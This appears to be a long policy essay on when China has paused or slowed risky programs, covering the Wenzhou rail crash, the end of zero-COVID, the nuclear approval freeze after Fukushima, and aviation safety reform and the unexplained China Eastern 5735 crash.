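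At about 7:30 p.m. lightning struck the LKD2-T1 signalling equipment and blew a fuse. The equipment then kept a signal on green and could no longer detect a train in the section. Railway Gazette reconstructs what happened next from the official report. A station technician noticed three faulty signals but missed the one wrongly showing green. The dispatcher in Shanghai, Zhang Hua, was handling at least ten trains in the storm. He told the driver of train D3115 to proceed with caution and stay below 20 km/h if he met red lights.

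The automatic protection system stopped D3115 in the faulty section. For more than seven minutes the driver could not restart it, and he could not reach Zhang by radio. The section looked empty on Zhang's display, so at 8:24 he cleared a second train, D301, to follow. About five minutes later D3115 moved into a working section and reappeared on the screens. The dispatchers tried to warn D301's driver, but the trains collided less than a minute later. Three carriages fell about 20 metres from a viaduct. Forty people died, and the official report counted 172 injured.

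The staff could have prevented the collision by stopping the trains until the signals worked. Wang Mengshu, deputy chief of the investigating committee, told Osnos that the maintenance workers did not know their jobs well enough, and that they did not want to stop the train and "didn't dare" to.

The equipment was also rushed. A subsidiary of the state signalling company developed it over six months from June 2007, and it won first prize in the industry's awards for new technology in 2008. According to the journalist Han Qiao, investigators found that the subsidiary never set up a formal development team or tested the system comprehensively, and that the ministry let Wenzhou install it before it had been tested enough.

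Pressure to build fast is well documented, but no known order shows that a particular date cut short any test. An engineer who worked on the railway told Osnos that he couldn't say which step got too little time, "because the whole process was compressed". The evidence for a link to the party's anniversary is weaker. The threat to bonuses may explain why staff were reluctant to stop trains three weeks after the Beijing–Shanghai opening, but this explanation depends on one manager's testimony and on Wang's reading of his colleagues' motives.

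### The buried wreckage and the report

Workers began burying parts of the wreckage the next day, and trains were running again in less than two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China pledges open, transparent inquiry of train crash* (2011). Many people suspected that officials were destroying evidence. An unnamed railway worker told the Zhengzhou Evening News (2011) that the site was too cramped for heavy machinery, so crews had pushed wreckage into a pit to make room. He said crews had also buried wreckage after a 2008 crash in Shandong, but after investigators there had finished collecting evidence.

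Rescuers had also called off the search before someone found a two-year-old child alive in the wreckage. When reporters questioned the burial, a ministry spokesman answered, "Whether or not you believe it, I believe it," and people mocked the line online. Propaganda officials ordered editors to play down the crash, but passengers had phones, and one had posted about the stalled train before the collision.

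The anger had some effect. The authorities dug up the wreckage, and within a week they raised the compensation for each death to 915,000 yuan, from the 500,000 some families had provisionally accepted. Premier Wen Jiabao went to Wenzhou and promised an open inquiry. Its report was due by November 20, and state media criticised the government when it missed that deadline, according to MCLC's *54 officials blamed for train crash*.

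The report, released on December 28, blamed serious design flaws, sloppy management and a poor response to the lightning strike. It held 54 people responsible, including Liu, who was a convenient culprit because he had already fallen from power. But the cabinet also criticised the ministry for its handling of the rescue and its slowness in releasing information. The report discussed whether rapid construction had contributed to the faults, though Railway Gazette noted that the report did not say whether investigators had found similar problems elsewhere. *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011) reported that the ministry did change the controls on at least three lines and recall the flawed equipment.

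### How much changed on the railways?

The new railway minister ordered a two-month safety check the day after the Wenzhou train crash. In August the cabinet lowered train speeds further, and the ministry halted construction of new lines, recalled 54 trains, and planned to cut rail investment by 15 percent in 2012. Yang and Cao (2012), in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*, say the government admitted it had expanded the network too quickly. They also say the ministry was in serious financial difficulty, so some of the slowdown would probably have come without the crash.

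The pause was short. Two days after investigators finished, the state news agency reported the approval of a new high-speed line to Xi'an's airport, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Blames Control System Flaws for Chinese High-Speed Rail Crash* (2012). A tunnel subcontractor told Osnos in 2012 that the anti-corruption clean-up had been for show. On the first anniversary, police followed a survivor who tried to visit the site.

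Sun (2012), in *The important revelation of "7·23" passenger train accident*, called for better management of product development, stricter approval of new equipment and a more orderly pace of construction. In March 2013 the government abolished the railways ministry, transferring the trains to a state company and regulation to a new National Railway Administration. Both still answer to the same government, but the body that builds the railways no longer approves its own equipment.

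Speeds later rose again. Trains between Beijing and Shanghai, which initially ran at no more than 300 km/h, began running at 350 km/h in 2017, and by June 2022 trains ran at that speed on nearly 3,200 kilometres of line, according to Xinhua's *Beijing-Wuhan High-speed Rail Starts Operation at 350 km/h* (2022). The increase could mean that caution had faded, or that six more years of experience had made the higher speed reasonable.

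The later safety record favours the second explanation, but only weakly. A World Bank specialist told Osnos that Chinese high-speed trains carried at least 400 million people a year in the four years around the crash, or one fatal collision in roughly 1.6 billion trips. Xinhua reported in June 2026 that, according to the operator, the Beijing–Shanghai line alone has safely carried more than 2.3 billion passenger trips since it opened. That one line's record is weak evidence because, at the old rate, that many trips would produce about 1.4 such crashes on average, with about a 24 percent chance of none.

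The whole network provides a better test. China's railways carried 4.255 billion trips in 2025, according to China Daily (2026). If only half were on high-speed trains, the old rate would mean more than one crash like Wenzhou that year. A single collision is a poor basis for a rate, but the network has carried very heavy traffic for years, and grown to more than 50,000 kilometres by the end of 2025, without another such passenger disaster. According to CGTN's *Two deadly crashes in nine months* (2026), Spain had two deadly high-speed crashes within nine months in 2026.

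Staff have not always been as safe as passengers. A derailment in Guizhou killed a driver in June 2022. In November 2025 an inspection train hit a maintenance crew in Kunming and killed 11 people. The Kunming accident happened because people ignored a basic routine. Xinhua's *Probe finds safety violations behind fatal railway accident in SW China* (2026) reports that the site supervisor had started work before the dispatch order arrived, and that the regulator's published findings also blamed lax management and repeated violations.

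### The end of zero-COVID

For nearly three years, officials used mass testing, tracking, quarantine and city lockdowns to keep COVID-19 infections near zero. This is the strongest evidence that a campaign can protect the public on a large scale. SCCEI's *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China's Zero-COVID Exit*, a brief on research by Guojun He, Shuo Li and Yucheng Quan, calls China the only major economy to prevent population-wide infection from 2020 to mid-2022.

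The Omicron variant, which emerged in late 2021, spread too easily for these methods to contain. The government eased its rules slightly on November 11, 2022, and abandoned most of them on December 7. Zhuoran Li argues in The Diplomat that Beijing meant to loosen the policy gradually after that autumn's party congress but ended it by accident. If so, the sudden end would fit Zhou's account, with officials overdoing leniency as they overdo whatever else their superiors seem to want.

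The virus then swept the country. Hospitals lacked antiviral drugs and intensive-care beds, booster protection was past its peak, and panic buying emptied pharmacies of fever medicine. The government reported 121,000 COVID deaths through early May 2023. Du, Wang and colleagues estimate 1.41 million between December and February. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, published in 2023, estimates 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months. Estimates based on internet searches are as low as about 713,000, partly because they use a higher baseline for normal winter deaths.

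He, Li and Quan looked for deaths that officials could not easily hide. They followed 10,705 prominent people over 65, including academicians and members of the national legislature, whose institutions publish death notices. In the last week of 2022, deaths in this group were more than ten times the usual number. The economists applied the group's death rates by age and sex to the whole population and estimated at least 1.44 million excess deaths among people over 65, with an exploratory upper estimate of 2.56 million.

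They call 1.44 million a lower bound because they assume that elites, who get better medical care, were no more likely to die than ordinary people of the same age and sex. This assumption is reasonable but not certain, because good care can also keep very frail people alive, and the brief notes that some of the most senior elites had severe underlying conditions. Even so, the official count is almost certainly far too low.

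The abrupt exit did not cause all of these deaths, since Omicron would have spread whenever the controls ended. More boosters, drugs and hospital beds would have saved some people, though it is unclear how many. The campaign probably prevented far more deaths than its badly prepared ending caused. China's total pandemic mortality remained below that of many comparable countries, and the economists estimate that India's was between 42 and 162 percent higher.

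### When is it possible to stop?

Stopping a project is least disruptive before other people's plans depend on it. In 2007 or 2008, more testing of the Wenzhou signalling equipment would mainly have delayed one product. Once railways across the country had installed it, fixing a fault meant changing the controls on working lines. Preparing for the end of zero-COVID was likewise easiest while infections were low and hospitals had time to build up supplies. Officials may have been reluctant to prepare then because it meant planning for the failure of a policy they were supposed to make succeed.

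Stopping has more serious consequences once a leader has announced a date or staff stand to lose pay. In the spring of 2011, the ministry could still slow the Beijing–Shanghai trains, but postponing the opening would have spoiled an anniversary event. On the night of the Wenzhou crash, holding the trains would have been technically simple, but staff apparently feared the consequences.

A disaster can make stopping politically easy again, because leaders no longer have to defend the old pace. Liu's dismissal had already made it easier to reduce speeds, and after the crash the ministry halted new construction within weeks. A disaster in another country can have the same effect, as the government's nuclear pause after Fukushima shows.

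The end of zero-COVID also had a point of no return. In early November 2022 the government could still have chosen a slower exit, but by late December so many people had caught the virus that restoring the controls would have achieved very little.

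## Why could China pause nuclear power after Fukushima?

On March 16, 2011, five days after an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the Chinese government stopped approving new reactors. China was building more reactors than any other country, and the pause lasted 19 months. The railways slowed down after their own crash that July, but the nuclear program paused for safety checks without having had a serious accident in China.

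### Warnings before the accident

A large reactor generates about one gigawatt (GW) of electricity. A 2007 plan called for 40 GW by 2020, but officials kept suggesting higher figures. By March 2011, China Daily (2011) was reporting a goal of 86 GW, eight times the capacity then running. The higher goals came partly from the stimulus package that also paid for high-speed rail, according to Planet Ark's *China Official Warns On Too Fast Nuclear Plans* (2009). Companies began building nine reactors in 2009 and ten in 2010.

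Several officials thought the expansion was too fast. Li Ganjie, head of the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), the country's nuclear regulator, warned in 2009 that expanding too quickly could threaten construction quality and safety, as Reuters reported in *China nuclear safety chief warns of over-rapid growth*. In July 2010 the government invited a review team from the IAEA. The team's report, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010), lists 250 regulatory staff for 11 operating reactors and 26 under construction, which the team judged too few.

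The State Council Research Office, which advises the cabinet, was blunter in January 2011. According to World Nuclear News' *Maintain nuclear perspective, China told*, the office said that most countries employed 30 to 40 regulators per reactor, while China had too few, and that China's regulators earned less than people in the industry and lacked independence. The office also worried that many of the 57 second-generation reactors that companies were building or planning would still be running in the 2070s. It recommended about 100 GW for 2020, although Eco-Business' *China should control pace of reactor construction, outlook says* gives its ceiling as 70 GW in operation. Both figures could be right if the 100 GW included 30 GW still under construction.

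Pressure from targets is well documented, but nobody has shown that it made a particular reactor unsafe. An IAEA official quoted in Oneindia's *China's plan to construct nuclear reactors at breakneck pace raises safety concerns* (2009) thought the operating plants were pretty safe and worried mainly about the shortage of trained inspectors.

### What the cabinet stopped

At first China said that Fukushima would not affect its plans, according to ENR's *Fallout From Japanese Disaster*. Then Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a State Council meeting that suspended approvals, including those for projects where preliminary work had already begun. The council also ordered inspections of every nuclear facility, a new safety plan and a revision of the long-term targets. Liu (2011) reported in *Approvals halted for new nuclear plants* that any project that failed the safety standards had to stop at once.

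The government paused approvals for new reactors, the stage at which stopping cost least. Operating reactors kept running, and work continued on 25 units that already had approval.

The inspectors knew from Fukushima what to look for. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down because radioactive atoms in its fuel keep decaying. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the generators that powered the cooling pumps. The fuel overheated and melted, and hydrogen from its hot metal casing exploded.

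More than 300 experts examined China's nuclear plants between March and October 2011, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to China* (2016). They concluded that all the power plants, operating or under construction, met Chinese rules and the latest IAEA standards. But they also found that some plants had incomplete instructions for handling a severe accident, or none. The experts found that the Qinshan site, south of Shanghai, lacked fully adequate protection against extreme floods, and that the risk of tsunamis along the coast needed more study. Later modelling of a large earthquake near the Philippines suggested that the waves would not seriously threaten Chinese plants.

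Li, Portner and Xu list the required improvements in *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*. By the end of 2012, plants had to waterproof openings and cable lines and obtain mobile generators and pumps. By the end of 2013, they had to improve flood defences, write the missing accident instructions, and prepare for hydrogen explosions and for emergencies at several reactors at once. More detailed calculations of the risk from external events were due by 2015.

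China's cabinet, the State Council, had a chance to end the pause early. By the end of 2011, the regulator had submitted a safety plan and its inspection report, which listed no major violations. But on February 8, 2012, the State Council approved neither document and asked for changes, according to the Belfer Center's *China’s Nuclear Energy Industry, One Year After Fukushima* (2012). The regulator published revised drafts for public comment in June.

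### Newer designs, coastal sites

The cabinet lifted the freeze in October 2012. According to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*, it would allow only a "small number" of new projects each year, all on the coast until 2015 and all using designs that met third-generation safety standards. Some of these designs, such as the American AP1000, can cool their fuel for a time without outside power or operator action.

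The rule limiting new plants to the coast hurt powerful interests. Three inland plants, in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi, had been preparing to start construction. Ramana and King (2017) recount in *A New Normal?* that provincial governments and nuclear companies argued against the ban on the grounds that the coast had too few sites left to meet Beijing's own capacity targets. In March 2016 the head of the National Energy Administration replied that coastal plants were enough to meet the target, and that inland building would resume only if safety could be "absolutely guaranteed". By then the target for 2020 was 58 GW, well below earlier hopes, and China reached only about 51 GW.

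The rule has lasted. Every site named in World Nuclear News reports of approvals from 2023 to 2026 is on the coast, including those in *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026).

The design rule is harder to judge. China's two main nuclear companies announced their own third-generation reactors within a year of Fukushima. The AP1000 went through 19 design revisions at the American regulator, and it built on an earlier model that had taken a decade to certify. Ramana and King suspected that the Chinese designs were third-generation in name only, and cited analysts who called them improved versions of an older reactor. But the companies had started work on such designs before 2011, so the quick announcements are only weak evidence that the designs were rushed.

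Approvals stayed slow for years. The government approved eight reactors in 2015, then no ordinary commercial reactors from 2016 to 2018. It resumed approvals in 2019 at about half of today's rate.

### Why stopping was possible

China could meet its official target of 40 GW of nuclear capacity by 2020 without approving another reactor. In early 2011 it had 13 reactors in operation, with a capacity of 10.8 GW, and 28 under construction that would add 31 GW, for a total of almost 42 GW, according to Eco-Business' *China’s nuke power sector target too ‘aggressive’, says expert*. The pause put only the unofficial, higher goals at risk. Nuclear power also supplied only about 1 percent of the country's energy, and coal could easily cover a delay, although burning more of it worsened air pollution and kept miners in a dangerous job.

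The accident happened in Japan, so no Chinese official had to admit a mistake or protect a colleague before ordering inspections. This probably made the decision easier, though no published minutes or memoir confirms it. The officials who wanted slower growth also had their arguments ready. They already knew China had too few inspectors, and Fukushima made the shortage much harder to ignore.

Li Ganjie's career suggests that officials can give early warnings without ruining their careers. He still led the regulator in 2016, and he joined the Politburo in 2022. But his warning alone had not slowed construction, and the cabinet ordered the pause.

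The hazard was also familiar. Engineers could inspect a plant to see whether its generators would flood, which is much easier than looking for a hidden AI failure. They could measure plants against international standards, and the IAEA had made 39 recommendations the year before.

Public opposition helps to explain why the caution lasted, though it came too late to explain the initial decision, which was made in five days. Ramana and King cite surveys of people living near the Tianwan plant in Jiangsu province. Support for using nuclear power in China fell from 68 percent in 2008 to 32 percent in the weeks after Fukushima, while opposition to a plant in their own city rose from 13 to 54 percent. In Anhui province, retired officials petitioned against the planned Pengze plant just upstream on the Yangtze, and a county government accused the plant's developers of falsifying their environmental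 report. In August 2016, thousands of people in Lianyungang, near Tianwan, protested against a possible plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. The city suspended the project within days, but also arrested at least one person for allegedly spreading rumours.

Spare capacity also mattered more later, because the government could resist the inland provinces more easily when the country already had more power stations than it needed. Energy use was still growing by about 8 percent a year when the pause began, but growth fell to 2.2 percent in 2014 and 0.5 percent in 2015. The average nuclear plant supplied the grid for 437 fewer hours in 2015 than in 2014.

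Tu (2011) was not convinced by the pause. In *A Warning for China's Nuclear Sector*, he saw signs of a new "great nuclear leap forward" in a science plan published in July 2011, which called for a demonstration plant for the CAP1400, a new Chinese reactor, by 2015. He blamed a lack of checks on the nuclear industry. The plant missed the 2015 target by years.

### A larger regulator

The regulator grew quickly after Fukushima. The IAEA's 2016 review found that its annual budget had quadrupled to 45 million yuan and that the pay gap with industry had narrowed. The table shows the combined staff of the regulator's nuclear safety departments, regional offices and technical centre. The 2010 total is higher than the 250 staff given in the earlier review, probably because the two reviews counted the technical centre differently.

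| | Reactors operating | Under construction | Regulatory staff | Staff per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 26 | 321 | 9 |
| 2016 | 32 | 24 | 1,016 | 18 |
| 2025 | 59 | 32 | unknown | 11, if staff stayed at the 2016 level |

To keep the 2016 ratio, the regulator would have needed about 1,650 people by 2025. According to IAEA (2025), another review team that year called the regulator "strong, competent and trusted" but stressed that staffing had to keep up with the industry. A staff shortage was one of the two policy issues the team discussed with Chinese officials. The team also recommended a comprehensive program for overseeing safety culture, which suggests that the existing arrangements had gaps.

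The IAEA reviews are useful evidence because the teams included experienced foreign regulators who visited plants and interviewed staff. But the government invited the teams, and the IAEA promotes nuclear energy as well as nuclear safety. In 2016 many of the environmental monitoring documents were not available in English.

The NNSA does not answer to the companies that build reactors or the agencies that promote them. The railway ministry's inspectors did not have that kind of independence before 2013. However, the NNSA is part of the environment ministry. The State Council Research Office wanted to place it directly under the cabinet, and Li and colleagues called for a separate commission with its own budget, but neither change has happened. The Nuclear Safety Law, in force since 2018, makes operators responsible for safety and requires the disclosure of safety information. It cannot make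 the regulator independent of the cabinet, which approves each new plant and supervises the ministry.

China has had no known serious reactor accident, but its reactors have not run long enough for that to be strong evidence of safety. They have run for very roughly 650 reactor-years in total. The world had three severe accidents at nuclear power plants in about 15,000 reactor-years up to 2011. Even if China's plants were only as safe as that average, they would have had about an 88 percent chance of avoiding a severe accident.

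### The damaged fuel at Taishan

The French utility EDF owns 30 percent of the Taishan nuclear plant in Guangdong province, which has two French-designed reactors. In June 2021 foreign media reported a leak there. On June 13 the Chinese operator, China General Nuclear (CGN), said that the first reactor was running normally and had released no radiation. EDF announced the next day that radioactive gases had built up in the cooling water, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel failure confirmed at Taishan 1*. On June 16 the environment ministry gave the first official explanation, saying that about five fuel rods had damaged casings.

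The physical danger was small. The core has more than 60,000 rods, and Nuclear Engineering International puts the design limit for damaged rods at 0.25 percent, or about 150. Gases that leak from a rod stay in the sealed cooling system unless other barriers fail. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2021), the regulator denied a CNN report that it had raised the radiation limits outside the plant, and said it had reviewed only the limits for gases in the cooling water.

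The disclosure was much less reassuring. Hong Kong's government had to ask Guangdong for details after the French announcement (Associated Press, 2021). It is also unclear how long the operator had known. Nuclear Newswire dates the discovery to June 2020, a year before the public heard of it, but that may be an error, because Nuclear Engineering International reports the radiation increase was detected on June 14, 2021.

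On July 22 EDF said that it would shut down such a reactor in France to examine the damage and stop it from getting worse. CGN shut the reactor down within about ten days and did not restart it until August 2022. The operator accepted a year without the reactor's electricity over a fault that was within the legal limits. But the shutdown followed public pressure from a foreign partner, and there is no public evidence that the regulator asked for it. The newest plants mostly use Chinese designs and have no foreign owner who could speak up in the same way.

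### Is the present pace too fast?

The government approved ten reactors in 2022, ten in 2023, eleven in 2024 and ten in 2025. It approved another eight on July 31, 2026, bringing the total since 2022 to 49, according to *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* (Lin, 2026). The cabinet demanded "absolute nuclear safety" when it granted the latest approvals, according to *China approves 4 new nuclear power projects* (Global Times, 2026).

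The more immediate strain will come from finishing reactors already under construction. China Economic Review's *China approves eight new nuclear reactors* (2026) gives a goal of 110 GW in operation by 2030. China's capacity has just passed that of France, which has about 63 GW. Reaching the goal would take some 40 more large reactors, or about nine a year, compared with about three a year between 2016 and 2025. Each new reactor needs inspections and tests before it can start, so the regulator's work would peak just before the target date.

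A pause would also be more disruptive now than in 2011. If all 32 reactors that were under construction in July 2025 open by 2030, China will have roughly 100 GW of nuclear capacity. To reach 110 GW by then, it would need about ten more reactors, started after July 2025 and each finished in five years or less.

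## How did Chinese aviation become safe, and why is the China Eastern crash still unexplained?

Unlike China's nuclear regulator, which learned from an accident abroad, its aviation regulator had many accidents at home to learn from. Five crashes in the second half of 1992 killed 310 people in China, just over a fifth of the world's civilian air-crash deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China’s Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety*. Chinese airlines later became some of the safest in the world. In March 2022, a China Eastern Airlines jet dived into a hillside with 132 people aboard, and more than four years later the government had still not explained why.

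### How much safer did flying become?

By Chinese figures, the country's rate of major accidents per million flights was about seven times the world average in the 1970s, four times in the 1980s and 1.7 times in the 1990s. *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* (Pasztor, 2007) calls Chinese airlines "arguably the world's most dangerous" for much of the 1990s, which probably fits the first half of the decade better than the second. Pilots flew into violent storms and programmed autopilots carelessly. In June 1994 a Russian-built Tupolev crashed minutes after leaving Xi'an, killing all 160 people aboard. The authorities first blamed an engine explosion, but six months later charged five mechanics with wrongly reconnecting part of the autopilot system.

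Boeing calculated that the accident rate of Chinese airlines had fallen about tenfold between the mid-1990s and 2007. *China turned around its air safety record, but how safe is it?* reports that after a regional jet crashed in November 2004, Chinese airlines had no fatal crash until August 2010, when a Henan Airlines plane hit the ground while trying to land in fog and 44 people died. The China Eastern crash came nearly 12 years later.

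A run that long is very unlikely to be luck. China's airports handled 4.2 million takeoffs and landings in 2008 and 11.1 million in 2018. Each domestic flight involves one of each, so Chinese airlines probably made at least 40 million flights between the two crashes. The worldwide average for 2021 to 2025 was one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, according to the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), which represents airlines. At that rate, Chinese airlines would have had about seven fatal accidents, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a thousand. The worldwide rate was higher a decade earlier, which makes the Chinese record more impressive.

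IATA also counts accidents that only damage an aircraft. Its North Asia region, which is mostly China, averaged 0.18 accidents of all kinds per million flights over those five years, compared with 1.27 worldwide. This is weaker evidence, because an airline could hide a scraped tail much more easily than a crash.

### A separate regulator, foreign help and slower growth

For decades the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) flew the planes, ran the airports and regulated itself. *Aviation Policy and Performance in China* (Zhang, 2007) describes how the government split up these jobs. The government first separated civil aviation from the air force, then from the late 1980s set up six airlines so that CAAC no longer carried passengers itself. In 2002 it merged the state airlines into three large groups and gave them to the commission that manages state companies. CAAC could then punish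 an airline without losing its own money. But the crashes of 1992 happened just as the government was finishing the first stage, so the split alone was not enough to make flying safe.

The leadership was unusually open about those crashes. In 1993 state newspapers quoted senior officials who blamed the crashes on lax procedures and broken rules. The government dismissed the head of CAAC, and his successor approved the disclosure of scores of near-accidents, in which pilots had shut down engines in flight, scraped wingtips on landing or run off runways. This publicity runs counter to Drexel and Kelley's argument that Chinese censorship prevents disasters from leading to reform.

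Boeing helped because its executives worried that Chinese crashes would hurt sales. About a week after the Xi'an disaster, it began offering free safety courses for hundreds of Chinese controllers and airline staff. Boeing, and later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), helped China rewrite its aviation rules. Beijing, for its part, wanted to avoid American restrictions on Chinese flights to the United States.

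The new rules were largely American, but their promoters called them "international standards" to avoid offending national pride, according to China Economic Review's review of James Fallows's book *China Airborne*. One rule was the minimum equipment list, which specifies the parts that may be out of order when a plane takes off. Before that, staff might let a plane fly if a part looked fine.

CAAC also tried to restrain growth. It threatened more than once to halt deliveries of new aircraft until it had a multiyear safety plan in place and was confident that the airlines took the plan seriously. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) praised China for holding safety constant and letting the rate of growth vary. But the limits were fairly loose. Traffic still grew 19.5 percent in the first half of 2007, and China Economic Review noted that airlines could get around a cap on aircraft purchases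 by leasing.

In April 2002 an Air China jet hit a hillside near Busan in South Korea, killing 129 people. A few weeks later, a passenger who had taken out several life-insurance policies set fire to a plane off Dalian, and 112 people died. China's leaders promoted Yang Yuanyuan, an airline pilot and CAAC's deputy head, to run the agency and warned him that they would change its leadership again if safety did not reach world standards.

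Yang restricted the creation of new airlines, and CAAC required pilots to have more experience. Yang let American and other foreign investigators visit the site of the November 2004 crash within hours. China also allowed IATA to audit all its airlines and eventually publish the findings, though IATA was CAAC's partner as well as its auditor. Pasztor reports that Yang seemed anxious to take the controls during a rough approach to a mountain airport in 2007. He stayed out of the pilot's seat because his own agency allowed only specially trained pilots to land there.

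### Which change mattered most?

The reforms overlapped, and none of these accounts separates their effects. Fuller, in *China's Air Safety Overhaul*, attributes the improvement mainly to the copying of foreign rules and to an accountable official with wide powers. He notes that crash rates stayed high in the late 1990s, after the foreign help had begun, which suggests that the new rules were not enough without a regulator strong enough to enforce them. But crashes are so rare that an apparent turning point in 2002 could be partly luck, particularly since one of that year's two disasters was arson. Chinese airlines were also replacing Soviet-designed aircraft with newer Western ones, which would probably have reduced accidents under any regulator.

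The effect of the audits is just as hard to isolate. In 2025, airlines on IATA's audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines, but well-run airlines may be more willing to be audited.

Experience elsewhere suggests that a strong regulator matters. FlightGlobal argues that countries with bad safety records can improve quickly if the government funds proper oversight and gives the aviation authority autonomy and the legal power to suspend airlines. It discusses Nigeria, whose regulator said it had suspended or cancelled more than 20 airline certificates, and Taiwan, which had a very poor record in the 1990s. Neither is governed like China, so a one-party state is evidently not required, although it may help a determined regulator act faster.

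Fuller adds that the 2008 Beijing Olympics gave Yang a deadline. If he is right, this political deadline made people safer, because a crash shortly before the Games would have embarrassed the whole country. But the effect is only inferred, and Pasztor's article, which Fuller recommends for the details, does not mention the Olympics.

### Why aviation could learn

Pilots and airlines share passengers' interest in avoiding a crash. Foreign passengers and insurers could also take their business elsewhere, as satellite insurers could after the Xichang disaster. And because Chinese airlines flew the same Boeing and Airbus models as foreign airlines, they could learn from faults found abroad.

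Flight recorders make it harder to invent a convenient cause. Many airlines also check recorder data from ordinary flights for hard landings or overly fast approaches, so they can retrain a crew before anyone gets hurt. Fallows calls aviation's way of learning from failure "de-personalized", meaning that investigators focus on what went wrong with the system.

Flight recorders can show that a pilot landed too fast, but not that he was exhausted. In the United States, regulators, airlines and pilots' unions responded to crashes in the mid-1990s with voluntary reporting programs that did not punish airlines or pilots when mistakes came to light, according to a 2021 article by Pasztor quoted by Econlib.

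Chinese regulators have relied more on penalties, which can discourage such reports. The criminal charges against the Xi'an mechanics are an early example. China's low rate of fatal accidents suggests that penalties have not done great harm, but it does not indicate how many smaller mistakes people hide, or whether the record would be even better without the threat of punishment.

A pilots' protest in 2008 is a small sign that quieter ways of raising complaints were not working. Crews on 18 China Eastern flights out of Kunming turned back in midair, or landed and flew back without letting the passengers off. The pilots were unhappy about pay, restrictive contracts, grueling schedules and lack of rest. CAAC fined the airline about $215,000 and took away some of its routes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Skies not so bright for China pilots*. The fine may have deterred another protest,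 but pilot fatigue is also a safety problem.

### The loss of flight 5735

On March 21, 2022, China Eastern flight 5735 left Kunming for Guangzhou with 123 passengers and nine crew. Three pilots were aboard, one of them a trainee. The Boeing 737-800 was less than seven years old. At about 2:20 p.m. it fell from its cruising altitude of 29,000 feet to about 7,400 feet, climbed briefly, then plunged again and hit a hillside in the Guangxi region, killing everyone aboard.

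CAAC's preliminary report, published on April 20, found nothing wrong with the plane's maintenance, the crew's qualifications or the weather, and gave no cause. On May 17 The Wall Street Journal reported US officials' preliminary assessment that someone in the cockpit had crashed the plane intentionally (FLYING, *Data Suggests Intentional Nosedive in China Eastern Plane Crash*). CAAC replied that the American officials in the investigation had told it they had released no information to the media (Whitley, 2022). It had already complained that speculation about the crash had "gravely misled the public".

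CAAC's next two updates were short. In March 2023, it called the accident "very complicated and very rare" and said it was still investigating. A year later, it said it had found no pre-takeoff faults in the aircraft's systems, structure or engines, according to Insurance Business' *Chinese authorities accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash*. It published no update in March 2025.

When a member of the public asked why there had been no update, CAAC reportedly replied in May 2025 that releasing an interim report could "endanger national security and societal stability". The reply circulated on Chinese social media. AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns* and other outlets reported the refusal, but outsiders have not confirmed that the document is genuine. The fourth anniversary of the crash, in March 2026, also passed without an update.

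### What the American data show

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was involved from the start because American companies made the plane and its engines. Its laboratory in Washington recovered the data from the damaged recorders. In January 2026 a Chinese citizen asked for the board's records under the US Freedom of Information Act. On April 29 the board released 1,959 pages, including a 33-page recorder report dated July 1, 2022, according to Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*.

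The report says that while the plane was cruising, the fuel switches for both engines "moved from the run position to the cutoff position" (quoted in Malay Mail, 2026). The engines slowed and the autopilot disconnected. About three seconds later, someone pushed a control column sharply forward, and the plane dived and rolled through at least one full turn. The control wheels moved back and forth. The flight data recorder lost power about 23 seconds after the fuel cutoff, at around 26,000 feet.

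Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told the New York Times that the movements looked intentional and that the back-and-forth motion suggested a struggle between two people. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, agreed that the commands came from the cockpit but thought the evidence of a struggle was "not overwhelming or totally conclusive", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026). Chen and Broderick's *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* reports that the NTSB analysis found no technical fault that would explain the crash.

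A deliberate act is therefore by far the most likely explanation, but the data do not show who moved the switches or why. The data also end more than a minute before impact. The brief climb near the end of the flight could mean somebody was trying to save the plane, though a fast-diving airliner can also pitch up by itself.

The cockpit voice recording could resolve some of these questions, because the recorder has a backup battery and kept running after the engines stopped. NTSB engineers recovered all four audio channels, gave the files to CAAC and kept no copies, so CAAC has the only known recording. Posts about the American documents began disappearing from Chinese social media within about a day. In May 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson declined to answer a question about the documents, according to American Courant.

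### The rule on accident reports

The rule comes from Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation. The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built the plane may take part. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final report within 12 months. If the final report takes longer, they should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash, describing their progress and any safety issues they have found. The investigation's stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

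China met the 30-day deadline and published two thin interim statements, but it published nothing on the third or fourth anniversary of the crash. The treaty has no real penalty for this beyond diplomatic pressure. Other countries also often fall short. IATA found that only 63 percent of the reports on accidents investigated between 2019 and 2023 met the treaty's requirements. The rate was 67 percent in North Asia and 19 percent in Africa.

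Governments have also resisted the conclusion that a pilot crashed a plane on purpose. Egypt never accepted the American investigators' finding that the actions of a relief first officer caused the loss of EgyptAir flight 990 in 1999. American and Indonesian investigators disagreed about a 1997 SilkAir crash. In both cases, however, outsiders could compare the competing explanations.

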